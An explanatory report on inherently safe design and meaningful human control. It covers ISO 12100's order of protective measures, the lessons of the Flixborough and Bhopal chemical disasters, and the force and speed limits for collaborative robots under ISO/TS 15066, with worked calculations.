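# Inherently safe design and meaningful human control: how safeguards are built into technology

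## What inherently safe design and human control mean

Inherently safe design and meaningful human control are two ways of keeping technology from doing harm. In inherently safe design, engineers remove or reduce a danger by changing the product itself. For example, a factory that switches to a harmless solvent no longer has to keep its workers away from a toxic one. People have meaningful human control over a machine that acts on its own when they can shape what it does and can answer for the result. Having a person nearby is not enough. The first idea comes from the chemical industry and machine building. The second comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and writers on self-driving cars and artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted it.

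### Hazard, harm and risk

Inherently safe design and meaningful human control both depend on a few terms that engineers use more strictly than most people do. These terms are defined in ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), a national edition identical to the 2010 international text, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or a toxic chemical. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so the same hazard can carry very different risks. For example, an open pit is a greater risk beside a school path than in a fenced field because more people are likely to fall in.

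The standard does not cover damage to property, domestic animals or the environment. That scope is too narrow outside machine safety. A program allowed to send money from a bank account is also hazardous, even though a misdirected payment physically injures no one.

A safeguard, in the wide sense, is anything people put into a system's design or use to prevent or reduce harm. ISO 12100 calls this a "protective measure" and keeps the word "safeguard" for guards and protective devices. Guards, alarms, monitors and interlocks (devices that stop a machine from running while, say, its cover is open) all leave the hazard in place and stand between it and people, so this report calls them "added protection". Safety here means protection from accidents, while security means protection from people who intend harm. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* (van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues, 2021), a comparison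 of engineering fields, draws this distinction.

### The order of protective measures

ISO 12100 puts protective measures into three steps, and designers have to take them in sequence for each hazard.

1. **Inherently safe design.** The designer eliminates the hazard, or reduces the risk, by changing the machine itself, without guards or protective devices. This can mean widening the gap between two moving parts until a hand passes through unhurt, or narrowing it until no finger fits. It can also mean limiting force, mass or speed, or using granules where a powder would raise dust.
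2. **Guards and protective devices.** A guard is a physical barrier. A protective device does its work in some other way, for example by stopping the machine when a person breaks a beam of light. The step also takes in "complementary" measures such as the emergency stop.
3. **Information for use.** Signs, warnings and instructions tell users about the risk that remains, and about the training and protective equipment they need.

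The measures come in this order because a property of the machine itself is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can get round them, and users may not follow instructions. Standards Malaysia bases this on experience and cites no failure rates. The order also rests on the assumption that a hazard without any protective measure will sooner or later hurt somebody. A gap too narrow for a finger can't be switched off, but a guard can be defeated, and people have motives for doing so. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the standard, lists several, including that the measure slows production or is hard to use.

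Putting design first also means removing hazards early, which is often when designers know least about them. Engineers learn the risks of a new technology as development goes on, but they also become less able to change it. Van Gelder and colleagues discuss this problem, usually called the Collingridge dilemma.

The three steps are cumulative. After each one, the designer estimates the risk again and checks whether the new measure has created another hazard. Warnings must not replace the first two steps, however many there are. Some risk will still remain, which is why chemical engineers who follow Trevor Kletz, the British pioneer of the idea in their field, prefer to say "inherently safer".

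The boundary between the first and second steps is less clear than the list suggests. In the 2010 edition, rules for control systems (the electronics and software that run a machine) are part of inherently safe design. The 2025 draft moves them to the clause on guards and protective devices. One argument for the move is that a fault or a changed setting can remove a speed limit that exists only in software, but not one set by the motor's limited power. The draft otherwise keeps the three steps and the reason for them, but it failed in a vote in late 2025. A third draft followed in August 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, so the 2010 edition still applies.

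### Four strategies of safe engineering

Philosophers of technology have sorted the same practices in another way. Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson (2008), in *Principles of Engineering Safety*, distinguish four strategies:

- *Inherently safe design* excludes a hazard instead of enclosing it.
- *Safety reserves* make a construction stronger than the expected load requires.
- *Safe fail* means that a fault brings the system into a state that does no harm.
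- *Procedural safeguards* are the things people do to stay safe, such as training, inspection and following rules.

Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) contains an earlier list of safety principles, with examples. For inherently safe design, he prefers fireproof materials to flammable ones that someone has to keep cool. For reserves, he cites the safety factor, usually the ratio of the greatest load a structure can survive to the load it actually bears. A bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load it will meet in practice. Under "negative feedback", a forerunner of safe fail, he lists the dead man's handle, which stops a train when the driver falls asleep. His fourth principle is a chain of independent barriers, each of which should still hold if the one before it fails.

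Hansson argues that engineers should use several strategies even if a calculation shows that one is enough, because they face uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, as well as risk, where they are known. Safety factors cover five sources of failure. Two of them, heavier loads and weaker materials than foreseen, can often be treated statistically. The other three are an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, a type of failure nobody has thought of, and human error. A calculation can hardly correct for these, since they can make the calculation itself wrong.

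Hansson tests the point on an imaginary successor to the *Titanic*. A shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. The same money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson holds that a good engineer keeps the lifeboats anyway, because the analysts may be mistaken and a mistake would be disastrous. The argument is persuasive where failure is catastrophic and the calculation has never been tested in practice. It gives less help in deciding how many barriers are enough, since the same doubt applies to any finite number.

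The four strategies do not match the ISO steps exactly. ISO 12100 counts extra strength in ropes and chains as inherently safe design, while Möller and Hansson put it under a separate strategy. ISO 12100 also counts pressure-limiting valves as inherently safe design, while Hansson classifies the safety valve of a steam boiler as negative feedback. The ISO steps set the order in which a designer should try measures, while the four strategies describe how measures work.

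### A worked example: the robot lawnmower

A robot lawnmower cuts grass with nobody walking behind it, and its main hazard is the spinning blade. One model might have five protective features.

| Feature | Place in ISO 12100 | Möller and Hansson's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Light blades on pivots | Step 1, inherently safe design | Inherently safe design |
| Shield around the blades | Step 2, guard | No neat fit; a barrier in Hansson's earlier list |
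| Lift sensor that stops the blades | Step 2, protective device | Safe fail, in a loose sense |
| Stop button | Step 2, complementary measure | Mixed: safe stop, but a person has to act |
| Warning label | Step 3, information for use | Procedural safeguard |

The blades belong in the first row because they carry little energy. A moving body of mass *m* and speed *v* has kinetic energy of ½*mv*², which is why ISO 12100 lists limits on mass and speed among its inherently safe measures. In a made-up example, a 3-gram blade at 30 metres per second carries 1.35 joules, while a 300-gram steel bar at the same speed carries 135 joules. The pivot also helps, because a blade that swings back when it hits something hard transmits less of the disc's force. The blade can still cut a finger, so the designer goes on to the second step.

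On real mowers, the second step still leaves some risk. The German manufacturer STIHL fits a protective strip, but in its manual it claims only that the strip reduces thrown objects and accidental contact with the blade. Robomow's *RT user guide* (2021) warns that the blade keeps turning for up to two seconds after a safety sensor trips or someone presses the stop control. During that time, the safety of the owner's fingers depends on the third step, an instruction to keep clear until the blade has stopped.

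Safety also depends on when a sensor trips. The later a robot mower's lift sensor trips, the longer its blades spin in the open. The British committee voted against the 2015 European standard for these mowers, and the foreword to BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015) records the committee's concern about the lift sensor's 60° operating angle. In its 2017 standard for robot mowers, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) revised the requirements for blade stopping time and added a test with a probe that represents a standing child's foot.

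The lift sensor counts as safe fail only loosely, because lifting a mower is not a malfunction. It would fully qualify if a broken sensor wire also stopped the blades. The table has no example of a safety reserve, such as a shield that could withstand twice the hardest blow from a flying stone.

### In, on and out of the loop

The stop button works only if someone sees the danger, reaches the mower and presses it, so it is the only feature in the table that lets a person control the machine while it runs. Three common terms describe a person's role in controlling a system. With a human *in* the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. An owner who confirms every start is in the loop for starting the mower. A human *on* the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in, like an owner who watches from the terrace with a remote control. When the human is *out*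 of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene, as when the owner lets the mower run at night.

These terms describe a person's position, and "meaningful" adds that the person can do something useful from there. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid argues that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do so. They need enough time to understand what the system is about to do. Their knowledge should come from a source other than the system, as when a judge who receives a recommended sentence can also consult case law. Without such a source, they may end up clicking "OK" at every prompt and have no control even though they are in the loop. Skill fades without practice, which is a worry for drivers whose cars do most of the driving.

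People can also control a system by deciding beforehand whether to let it run. McDermid treats this as the proper form of control wherever an override is impossible, and it takes two forms. If stopping is harmless, designers can build in an automatic off switch, as stock exchanges do when they suspend trading in a share whose price leaves a set range. If a sudden stop would be dangerous, the system has to keep working until it reaches a state of minimum risk. A self-driving car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port. Whoever approves such a system needs good evidence that it can reach that state with some parts broken.

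Being in the loop does not guarantee a person meaningful control, and someone outside it may still have some through a well-informed decision to deploy the system. Human oversight, which means watching a system in use and correcting or stopping it, is one possible part of meaningful human control. One philosophical account sets two conditions for such control. The system's behaviour should respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people (tracking), and it should be traceable to at least one person who understands it and can bear responsibility (tracing).

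### Where a system works, and who answers for it

A decision to deploy a system makes sense only for stated conditions. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. For an automated car, this may mean certain roads, speeds and weather, and for the mower, a fenced lawn with gentle slopes and no children on it. Machine builders must similarly set a machine's "limits" before they assess its risks. Under ISO 12100, those limits include foreseeable misuse, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss the risk to a child on the lawn by writing "no children" in the manual. Tests inside the domain are weak evidence of how a system will behave outside it, so somebody or something has to detect when the system leaves the domain.

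A *responsibility gap* is a case of harm for which no person can fairly bear the responsibility. It arises when everyone did what others could reasonably ask of them, but the machine still did something none of them could have foreseen. Such cases are easier to imagine with machines that keep learning after they are sold. If the owner taped over the lift sensor or the maker skipped a test, someone is to blame even if the proof is hard to find, so there is no responsibility gap.

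How often gaps in responsibility occur depends partly on how much we ask of designers. In Hansson's example, people hold a bridge's engineers responsible if it collapses, but usually not if someone climbs its arches and falls. One reason to give designers a wider duty is that they can often solve problems that later users cannot, though no designer can foresee every use. A wider duty closes some gaps, but it also means blaming designers for things they had little chance to prevent.

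### What design leaves to people

Designers decide which hazards remain in a product, and the people who use it control those hazards. A mower's designers choose the weight of its blades, but whatever their choice, the owner still has to decide whether to run it while children are playing outside.

Design also limits how much the owner can do to prevent an injury. If a mower's blade takes two seconds to stop, an owner on the terrace cannot save a foot that is already under it, even if the owner is alert and the stop button is large. Training cannot shorten that delay, but a lighter blade or a closer shield can reduce the danger while the blade is stopping. A designer who relies on human control therefore has to ask, for each remaining hazard, whether a person will have the time, knowledge and skill to deal with it. If not, the designer has to return to the first step for that hazard.

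## Chemical plants: designing out the hazard after Flixborough

Chemical engineers began to study inherently safer design systematically after an explosion in 1974 near the English village of Flixborough. The plant belonged to Nypro and made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. It opened in 1967 with a process that started from phenol. In 1972 Nypro completed an extension that started from cyclohexane, a liquid that burns much like petrol. Large quantities of it circulated through the reactors under pressure at 155°C. According to the court of inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the change to cyclohexane made any leak potentially dangerous.

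### The explosion at Flixborough

In March 1974 workers found a crack in the fifth of the plant's six reactors. They removed that reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe. Robert Skelton of the University of Cambridge told Chemistry World that the pipe's designers drew the layout in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody pressure-tested the installed pipe, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*. The works engineer had left early that year, and the court of inquiry found that no remaining mechanical engineer had the qualifications and authority to deal with a complex or novel problem.

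The bypass failed on Saturday 1 June. According to the official explanation, summarised in The National Archives' *Flixborough, 1 June 1974*, the pipe had too little support to withstand a surge in pressure. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* puts the rapid release at 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane. The liquid was about 75°C above its normal boiling point, so it turned to vapour at once. The cloud reached a fired heater and exploded.

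The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room beside the unit, and damaged 1,821 houses. Many more people would have been at the plant on an ordinary working day. The court was cautious about concluding that a stronger control room would have helped, since people who survived the blast inside it might have died in the fires that followed.

The bypass was the main cause, but it does not explain why one broken pipe could destroy a whole plant. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd point out that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less cyclohexane, kept it below its normal boiling point or had a more distant control room. Those changes would also have limited the damage from leaks with other causes, whereas a better bypass would have prevented only this particular leak.

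### "What you don't have, can't leak"

In a 1977 lecture, published the next year as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Trevor Kletz of the British chemical company ICI asked whether plants needed such large stocks of dangerous material at all. Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer writing in the magazine CEP (2012), quotes Kletz's proposal that designers of new plants should make a low inventory, or stock of material, "one of our aims". Kletz did not want to ban large inventories, but he thought designers had until then simply accepted whatever quantity the design called for.

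The amount of material in a reactor depends on how fast it flows through and how long it stays there:

*inventory = flow × residence time*

At a flow of 1,000 kg an hour, a reactor with a residence time of five hours holds 5,000 kg. If engineers can complete the same reaction in six minutes, the reactor holds 100 kg. The plant makes as much as before, but a burst reactor can spill only a fiftieth as much.

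Inventory also depends on how much of the material reacts on each pass. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz explains that cyclohexane plants held so much because little of the material reacted each time. Most of it went round again, getting what he called "free rides". If, for example, only a tenth reacts on each pass, a plant has to pump 10,000 kg an hour through the reactor to convert 1,000 kg an hour, and with a five-hour residence time it holds 50,000 kg. A better catalyst may therefore improve safety more than another alarm would.

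A small inventory does not by itself limit a leak, because pumps may keep feeding the broken reactor. At 1,000 kg an hour, an hour's delay in closing a valve adds another 1,000 kg to the 100 kg already lost. Kletz suggests replacing some large reactors with long, thin tubes, because a tube's width limits the rate of a leak and a valve can stop it. In theory, a pipe 5 cm wide can carry 20,000 tonnes a year. The failure at Flixborough left two openings 70 cm wide, each with almost 200 times the area of such a pipe. Long tubes do not suit every reaction, since the pressure may drop too much along their length.

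### Four ways to reduce a hazard

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, sorts inherently safer design into four strategies, which it calls minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. Kletz used slightly different names for much the same ideas.

To *minimise* is to keep less of a dangerous material, or less energy, in the plant. Murphy and Ackroyd give the example of phosgene, a very toxic gas used to make other chemicals. Some manufacturers produce it on site as they need it, so they don't have to transport it or store large quantities.

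To *substitute* is to use a less dangerous material or reaction. One method of purifying helium passes the gas over very cold carbon. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen, the carbon takes up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Kletz describes a version that uses silica gel, which absorbs less well but cannot burn, so it removes the risk of that explosion.

To *moderate* is to keep the same material in a less dangerous state. In training slides, Sandia National Laboratories (2012) recommends storing ammonia as a refrigerated liquid instead of under pressure. The tank may hold just as much ammonia, but if it leaks, the cold liquid evaporates more slowly. At Flixborough, by contrast, the cyclohexane was hot enough to turn to vapour as soon as the pressure fell.

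To *simplify* is to remove complications that make mistakes more likely. At one plant, workers refitted important relief valves backwards after maintenance because both ends had identical flanges. The plant changed the flanges so that the valves would fit only the right way round (CEP, 2023). Sandia National Laboratories regards simplification as a weaker form of inherent safety because the dangerous material is still there. The new flanges, for example, make the relief valves more likely to work but don't reduce the pressure the valves are there to relieve.

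Added protection in a chemical plant can fail, just as machine guards can. Kletz's examples are a water spray whose valves do not open and fireproof insulation that a maintenance crew removes and forgets to put back.

### Bhopal: a stock the process did not need

In December 1984, toxic methyl isocyanate (MIC) gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. MIC was an intermediate, a substance made only to be turned into something else. Edwards (2022), in *Words from the Wise*, puts the toll at many thousands dead and more than half a million injured. He blames the design for two things in particular: the plant stored a large quantity of MIC unnecessarily, and many people lived too close to the plant.

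Kletz called such stocks "convenient but not essential". A store of MIC lets a factory go on making pesticide while the MIC unit is down for repair. Without the store, the MIC and pesticide units have to run in step, and a fault in one soon stops the other. Avoiding lost production is a reason to keep some stock, but it does not justify holding enough to poison a city.

The plant did have added protections. A refrigeration unit should have kept the MIC cold, but the operators had shut it down months earlier. A flare should have burned escaping gas, but maintenance workers had disconnected it. The scrubber, which neutralised gas with caustic soda, was too small for the flow that night. These barriers were less independent than they looked, because neglected maintenance can disable several at once.

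Added protections sometimes work. In 2008 a pressure vessel exploded at an insecticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two people. The plant kept MIC in a tank nearby. The company had foreseen an explosion close to the tank in its risk assessment, so it had installed a shield against debris and water cannons to keep the tank cool in a fire. Murphy and Ackroyd credit "inherent safety considerations" with preventing a much worse accident. But the shield and water cannons did not remove the MIC, so the case is better evidence for well-planned added protection than for inherent safety.

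According to Kletz, many companies drastically reduced their stocks of MIC and other dangerous intermediates after Bhopal. They could do so fairly quickly because the stocks were a convenience, and reducing them did not require inventing a new process.

### Comparing designs with a safety index

Few designs are better in every respect, so engineers need a way to compare them before building a plant. A safety index combines several properties of a process into one score. The best known is Dow Chemical's Fire and Explosion Index. To calculate it, the designer multiplies a number for how readily the material burns or reacts by factors for the process, such as high pressure or a large quantity.

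In a made-up example, a material factor of 16 and process factors of 2 and 3 multiply to give a score of 96. If a smaller inventory lowers the last factor from 3 to 2, the score falls to 64. The designer can repeat the calculation for another solvent or a lower temperature to see which change lowers the score most. The lower score does not mean an accident is a third less likely, because the score only ranks hazards.

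After Bhopal, Dow introduced a separate Chemical Exposure Index for toxic releases. It is mainly used to judge the danger to neighbours, based on how toxic and volatile a material is, how much of it the plant holds and how severe the process conditions are. One design option may score better for fire and another for toxicity, so the designer still has to decide how much extra fire risk is acceptable for a smaller danger of poisoning.

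Murphy and Ackroyd describe a similar conflict over solvents. A solvent that boils at a low temperature can keep a runaway reaction from getting hotter, because the heat boils it off. But the solvent also gives off more vapour, which may catch fire. An index helps designers notice the conflict, though its weights already reflect someone's judgement about which danger matters more.

An index also rates only the plant as designed. A good score for the drawings at Flixborough would not have covered the bypass that workers fitted two years later, or the missing engineer. A score for one site also leaves out hazards that a change there creates at another.

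### How much safer the new designs are

The most detailed figures come from a phosgene plant that Dow bought in Portugal. Dow had little experience with phosgene, so it calculated its exposure index for the site. The result was 60% higher than for any other Dow operation in Europe. A large part of the problem was a liquid chlorine pipeline, which alone held 7,500 kg.

Dow began piping the chlorine as a gas, which cut the amount in the pipe by 90%, to about 750 kg. It also persuaded its supplier to deliver purer carbon monoxide, which made part of the plant's cleaning system unnecessary. The largest single inventory on the site fell from 50 tonnes to 1. Sandia National Laboratories also reports a 46% return on the investment, in slides that summarise an account by Dow's Richard Gowland.

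The inventory figures are the strongest part of this evidence. A vessel that holds 1 tonne cannot spill 50 from its own contents, however badly people maintain it. The slides also describe a "dramatic reduction" in the frequency and size of leaks but give no counts. Dow had fitted better pumps and valves and enclosed the new chlorine pipe in a second one with leak detection, and some of the improvement probably came from those measures. The account also comes from Dow itself.

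National figures are even weaker evidence about design. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that accidents under the main US chemical safety programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, a drop of 45%. These totals do not separate plants with safer designs from the rest, and the drop could also reflect better maintenance or changes in production. A fair test would compare accident rates at similar plants with and without such designs, but disasters are so rare that it would need many plants and many years. For now, the case for inherently safer design rests mainly on the fact that it limits how large an accident can be, and much less on proof that it makes accidents rarer.

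### Risks that move elsewhere

Critics of inherently safer design object that it may only move a hazard. A waterworks that replaces chlorine gas with bleach no longer keeps the gas on its site. But the 2023 article in CEP acknowledges that the bleach manufacturer may need more chlorine. If so, the manufacturer's neighbours bear some of the risk instead. Sandia National Laboratories list hiring another firm to make a product as a way to eliminate a hazard, though they label it "risk transfer".

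Smaller stocks can mean more deliveries and more connections. Suppose a plant replaces one 1,000 kg gas cylinder with ten 100 kg cylinders. If each connection is equally likely to leak and empty its cylinder, leaks become ten times as frequent and a tenth of the size, so the plant loses as much gas on average as before. The change makes sense if 100 kg would disperse before reaching anybody while 1,000 kg would reach a school, but it makes less sense if the person most at risk is the worker who connects the cylinders, who would face ten times as many leaks.

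Supporters reply that designers should count the hazards to everyone affected over a product's whole life, including transport. That answers the objection in principle, but in practice a company knows its own site best, and accidents there affect it more directly than accidents at a supplier. The comparison is therefore more reliable if someone outside the company also checks where the hazard went.

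### Cost and new hazards

Existing plants are hard to change because their owners have already paid for the reactors and pipes. Yet cost does not fully explain why companies have been slow to adopt safer designs. Kletz's example is Higee, a compact rotating machine that separates liquids by distillation. It could halve the cost of the distillation equipment, but that equipment was a small part of a project's total cost. Project managers did not want to risk a delayed start for a small saving, and plant managers doubted that rotating machinery would be reliable. Kletz proposed that each large company buy one or two units to gain experience and cover any losses centrally.

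The Portuguese plant shows that changes to an existing site can pay for themselves. Companies are more likely to publicise such successes than projects that lost money, so this return does not show what a typical plant would gain. Still, some improvements are cheap. For example, operators can choose a heating medium that never gets hot enough to cause an overpressure, so they do not have to rely on a control system to turn the heat down.

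Substitutes can also introduce new hazards. A pump without a seal cannot leak through one, but it may overheat quickly if it runs dry. In Portugal, Dow partly replaced the water in its cooling circuits with Freon 114 because water that got into the process caused corrosion, but Freon 114 damages the ozone layer.

A stronger vessel gives protection if it can contain the whole reaction, but otherwise it can make an accident worse by letting more energy build up before it fails. In 2007 a runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida burst a vessel and killed four people. The process normally ran at about 50 pounds per square inch (psi), but the vessel's emergency vent opened only at 400 psi, when nothing could stop the reaction. The vessel was rated at 600 psi, and Murphy and Ackroyd argue that less energy would have escaped if it had vented, or even burst, at a lower pressure.

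For these reasons, Hendershot insists that a process can be called inherently safer only with respect to a named hazard. Sandia National Laboratories make a related point by comparing flying across a country with driving. An airliner carries far more hazard than a car because it flies high and fast with tonnes of fuel on board, but flying is less risky because airlines control those hazards so well. Designers who cannot remove a hazard can sometimes control it as well as airlines do, but they have to maintain the controls for as long as the plant runs.

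### The US rule on safer-technology assessments

American regulators have disagreed for thirty years about whether to make companies look for safer designs. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined to require it, reasoning that safety teams already suggested such changes on their own. The agency reversed its position in 2017, rescinded the new requirement in 2019 before companies had to comply, and restored it in 2024. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* gives 10 May 2027 as the deadline for the assessments.

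The 2024 rule requires refineries and chemical manufacturers with processes in Program 3, the tier with the strictest accident-prevention requirements, to evaluate safer technologies and alternatives. Some must also assess whether inherently safer design is practicable. They do not have to adopt such a design, but they must adopt at least one passive measure, such as a containment wall, or an equally protective combination of other measures.

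In February 2026 the EPA proposed to drop the assessment for existing processes. Companies would instead have to carry one out for every new Program 3 process, in any industry, including new processes at old sites, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). The agency took comments until 11 May and expected to finish the rule late in the year. It had apparently not finished it by early October, so the 2024 duties and their deadline still stood. An Office of Management and Budget agenda entry estimates that the whole package of changes would save companies roughly $235 million to $242 million a year.

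The EPA argues that the assessments work best while a process is still being designed. Changes do cost least then, but the plants already running are the ones that can leak today, and the 49-tonne reduction in Portugal took place at an existing plant. Opponents of the proposal, quoted in The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*, cite an estimated 177 million Americans who live where an accident could reach them. That figure does not show how many accidents the assessments would prevent.

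The agency also objects that no specific data show that the current requirements reduce accidents. Such data could hardly exist for the assessments, because no federal deadline for them has arrived. New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California already require reviews of inherently safer design for certain dangerous substances. Comparing the accident records of plants covered by those rules with the records of similar plants elsewhere would be a better guide to what the federal rule could achieve than the national totals.

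## Collaborative robots: limits on force and speed

Robot designers can make collisions less harmful by limiting the energy of a moving arm, much as chemical engineers can make accidents less severe by limiting how much material a plant holds. They can express the energy limit as a top speed. Most industrial robots work behind fences because their arms are heavy and fast enough to kill. A collaborative robot, or cobot, shares its workspace with people, often without a fence, so its designers must assume it will sometimes bump into someone.

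ISO 10218 is the International Organization for Standardization's general safety standard for industrial robots. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, adds guidance for robots that share a workspace with people and describes four ways of doing so. The robot can stop while someone is in its area, let a person guide it by hand, or slow down and stop as people approach. In the fourth mode, power and force limiting, the robot may touch people while it works, as long as the contact stays below limits on force and pressure.

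### Making contact tolerable

A light arm that moves slowly carries little energy. Rounded edges and padding reduce pressure by spreading the force over more skin. A force of 100 newtons (N), about the weight of a 10 kg bag, produces ten times as much pressure on 1 cm² as on 10 cm². DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, recommends rounding, padding and light loads. It describes large, angular or heavy workpieces as unsuitable for collaborative work, since a heavy part in the gripper adds to the mass behind a blow.

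A robot arm's speed matters most when the person it hits can recoil. If the arm pins a hand against a table, it can keep pressing after it has stopped moving, so the force of its motors matters more. ISO/TS 15066 therefore treats the two cases separately, calling clamping "quasi-static contact" and a blow from which the body part can recoil "transient contact".

To check a workplace, engineers let the robot strike or squeeze a measuring device whose spring and pad imitate a part of the body. The workplace fails the check if either the force or the pressure is too high. If it fails, engineers normally lower the robot's force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high, they have to change the design, for example by using larger contact surfaces or a softer gripper. A trapped person must also have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

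### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

ISO/TS 15066 also contains a formula for the highest speed at which a robot may hit someone who can recoil. The formula models the robot and the part of the body it hits as two masses, and the soft tissue between them as a spring.

A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*. The permitted force therefore fixes the permitted energy:

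*E* = *F*²/2*k*

The energy of the collision depends on the speed *v* at which robot and person approach each other, and on their "reduced mass" *μ*:

*E* = ½*μv*², where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ

Here *m*ₕ is the mass of the body part and *m*ᵣ that of the robot. The reduced mass is smaller than either of them because each body gives way a little when they meet. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains the last step: the specification assumes that all of this energy goes into the body part. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

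*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

The specification sets the robot's mass at half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of the load. The parts near the base move less than the gripper, so counting all of their mass would overstate the impact.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a permitted force of 140 N for a blow to the chest. DGUV's guidance lists the same stiffness and force, but doubles the force to 280 N for a free impact. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, calculated an effective mass of 10.87 kg for the UR10e, a widely sold cobot.

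*μ* = (40 × 10.87)/(40 + 10.87) = 8.55 kg

*v* = 280/√(8.55 × 25,000) = 0.61 metres per second

That is less than half of normal walking speed. The collision energy is about 1.6 joules, as much as a one-litre bottle of water gains when it falls 16 cm. Because *v* is the speed at which the arm and the person approach each other, the arm has to move more slowly if the person is walking towards it.

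Designers can also use the formula to calculate how much faster a lighter robot may move. Halving the effective mass raises the permitted speed by a third, to 0.81 m/s, while a 5 kg load in the gripper lowers it to 0.53 m/s.

### How researchers measured the limits

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small metal plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers from industry and the general public until it began to hurt. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure. A robot that presses at the limit may therefore cause most people slight pain.

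German researchers took the force limits, including the 140 N limit for the chest, from a review of 180 publications and set them below the level that causes even minor injuries. The practice of doubling the limits for free impacts also came from earlier literature. ISO wrote in the specification that it expected the values to change.

Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report newer tests funded by the German accident insurers. To test clamping, a supervisor turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer. At the first slight pain, the volunteer used a hand-held switch that made the rod spring back. To test impacts, a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

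These tests produced about 29,000 individual results. The table compares some of the resulting force limits with those of ISO/TS 15066.

| Body part | 2016 limit, clamping | 2016 limit, impact | 2019 proposal, clamping | 2019 proposal, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 140 N | 280 N | 90 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 60 N | 80 N |
| Kneecap | 220 N | 440 N | 170 N | 310 N |
| Palm (weaker hand) | 140 N | 280 N | 160 N | 360 N |
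| Jaw muscle | 65 N | no higher value | 50 N | 70 N |

The proposed limits are much lower for the trunk but higher for the palm. With a limit of 110 N instead of 280 N, the robot in the chest example could move at only 0.24 m/s. The older force limit concerns injury and the newer one concerns pain, so the lower limit does not mean that a blow of 280 N would injure anybody. The new impact value for the breastbone is also based on only 20 people.

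Doctors admitted only volunteers of working age and turned away anyone with a condition that might put them at risk or distort the results. The limits may therefore be too high for people who are old or ill. Nobody tested the neck muscle, because a blow there could make a volunteer lose consciousness. Behrens and Pliske estimated its limit from the results for the jaw.

### How well the formula predicts a blow

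Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula with four commercial cobots and a device that stood in for a hand. The device could not recoil, but the robots sensed the collision and quickly backed away. The specification's definitions conflict in this case. The contact counts as clamping because the hand cannot move away, but the contact is as short as a free impact.

The speed the formula permits depends heavily on whether engineers treat the hand as free or immovable. For a free hand with a mass of 0.6 kg, it permits about 1.25 m/s. The researchers did not test such speeds because they expected forces above 500 N, the most their device could take. They then treated the hand as immovable, which lowered the speeds to between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s. One robot still struck with 427 N in one position, against a limit of 280 N, and with 292 N in another position at the same speed. The formula cannot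 predict this difference because it assigns a robot the same mass in every posture. For the back, the researchers report errors in the other direction, which would slow robots down needlessly.

Measurements at the actual workplace are more reliable, but Kirschner and colleagues estimate that they take more than five hours for three points of contact and two body parts. Engineers also have to repeat them whenever the workplace changes.

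Even an accurate force measurement is only indirect evidence about injuries. Kirschner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers lacked the injury data to judge how severe such contacts would be, and that a pain threshold does not measure harm. DGUV's guidance draws on accidents known to its experts but gives no counts. A blunt contact within the limits will probably be mild, but this doesn't show that workplaces with cobots have fewer injuries than those with fenced robots.

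### Limits in hardware and limits in software

A manufacturer can keep an arm below 0.61 m/s by fitting motors and gears that cannot move it any faster, or by fitting stronger ones and having a controller monitor the speed and stop the arm when it goes too fast. The formula gives the same result for both, but only the weak motor fully fits the definition of inherently safe design, because no fault or changed setting can remove its limit. DGUV's guidance mentions only miniature robots as inherently safe, and notes that users can normally adjust the limits of other robots.

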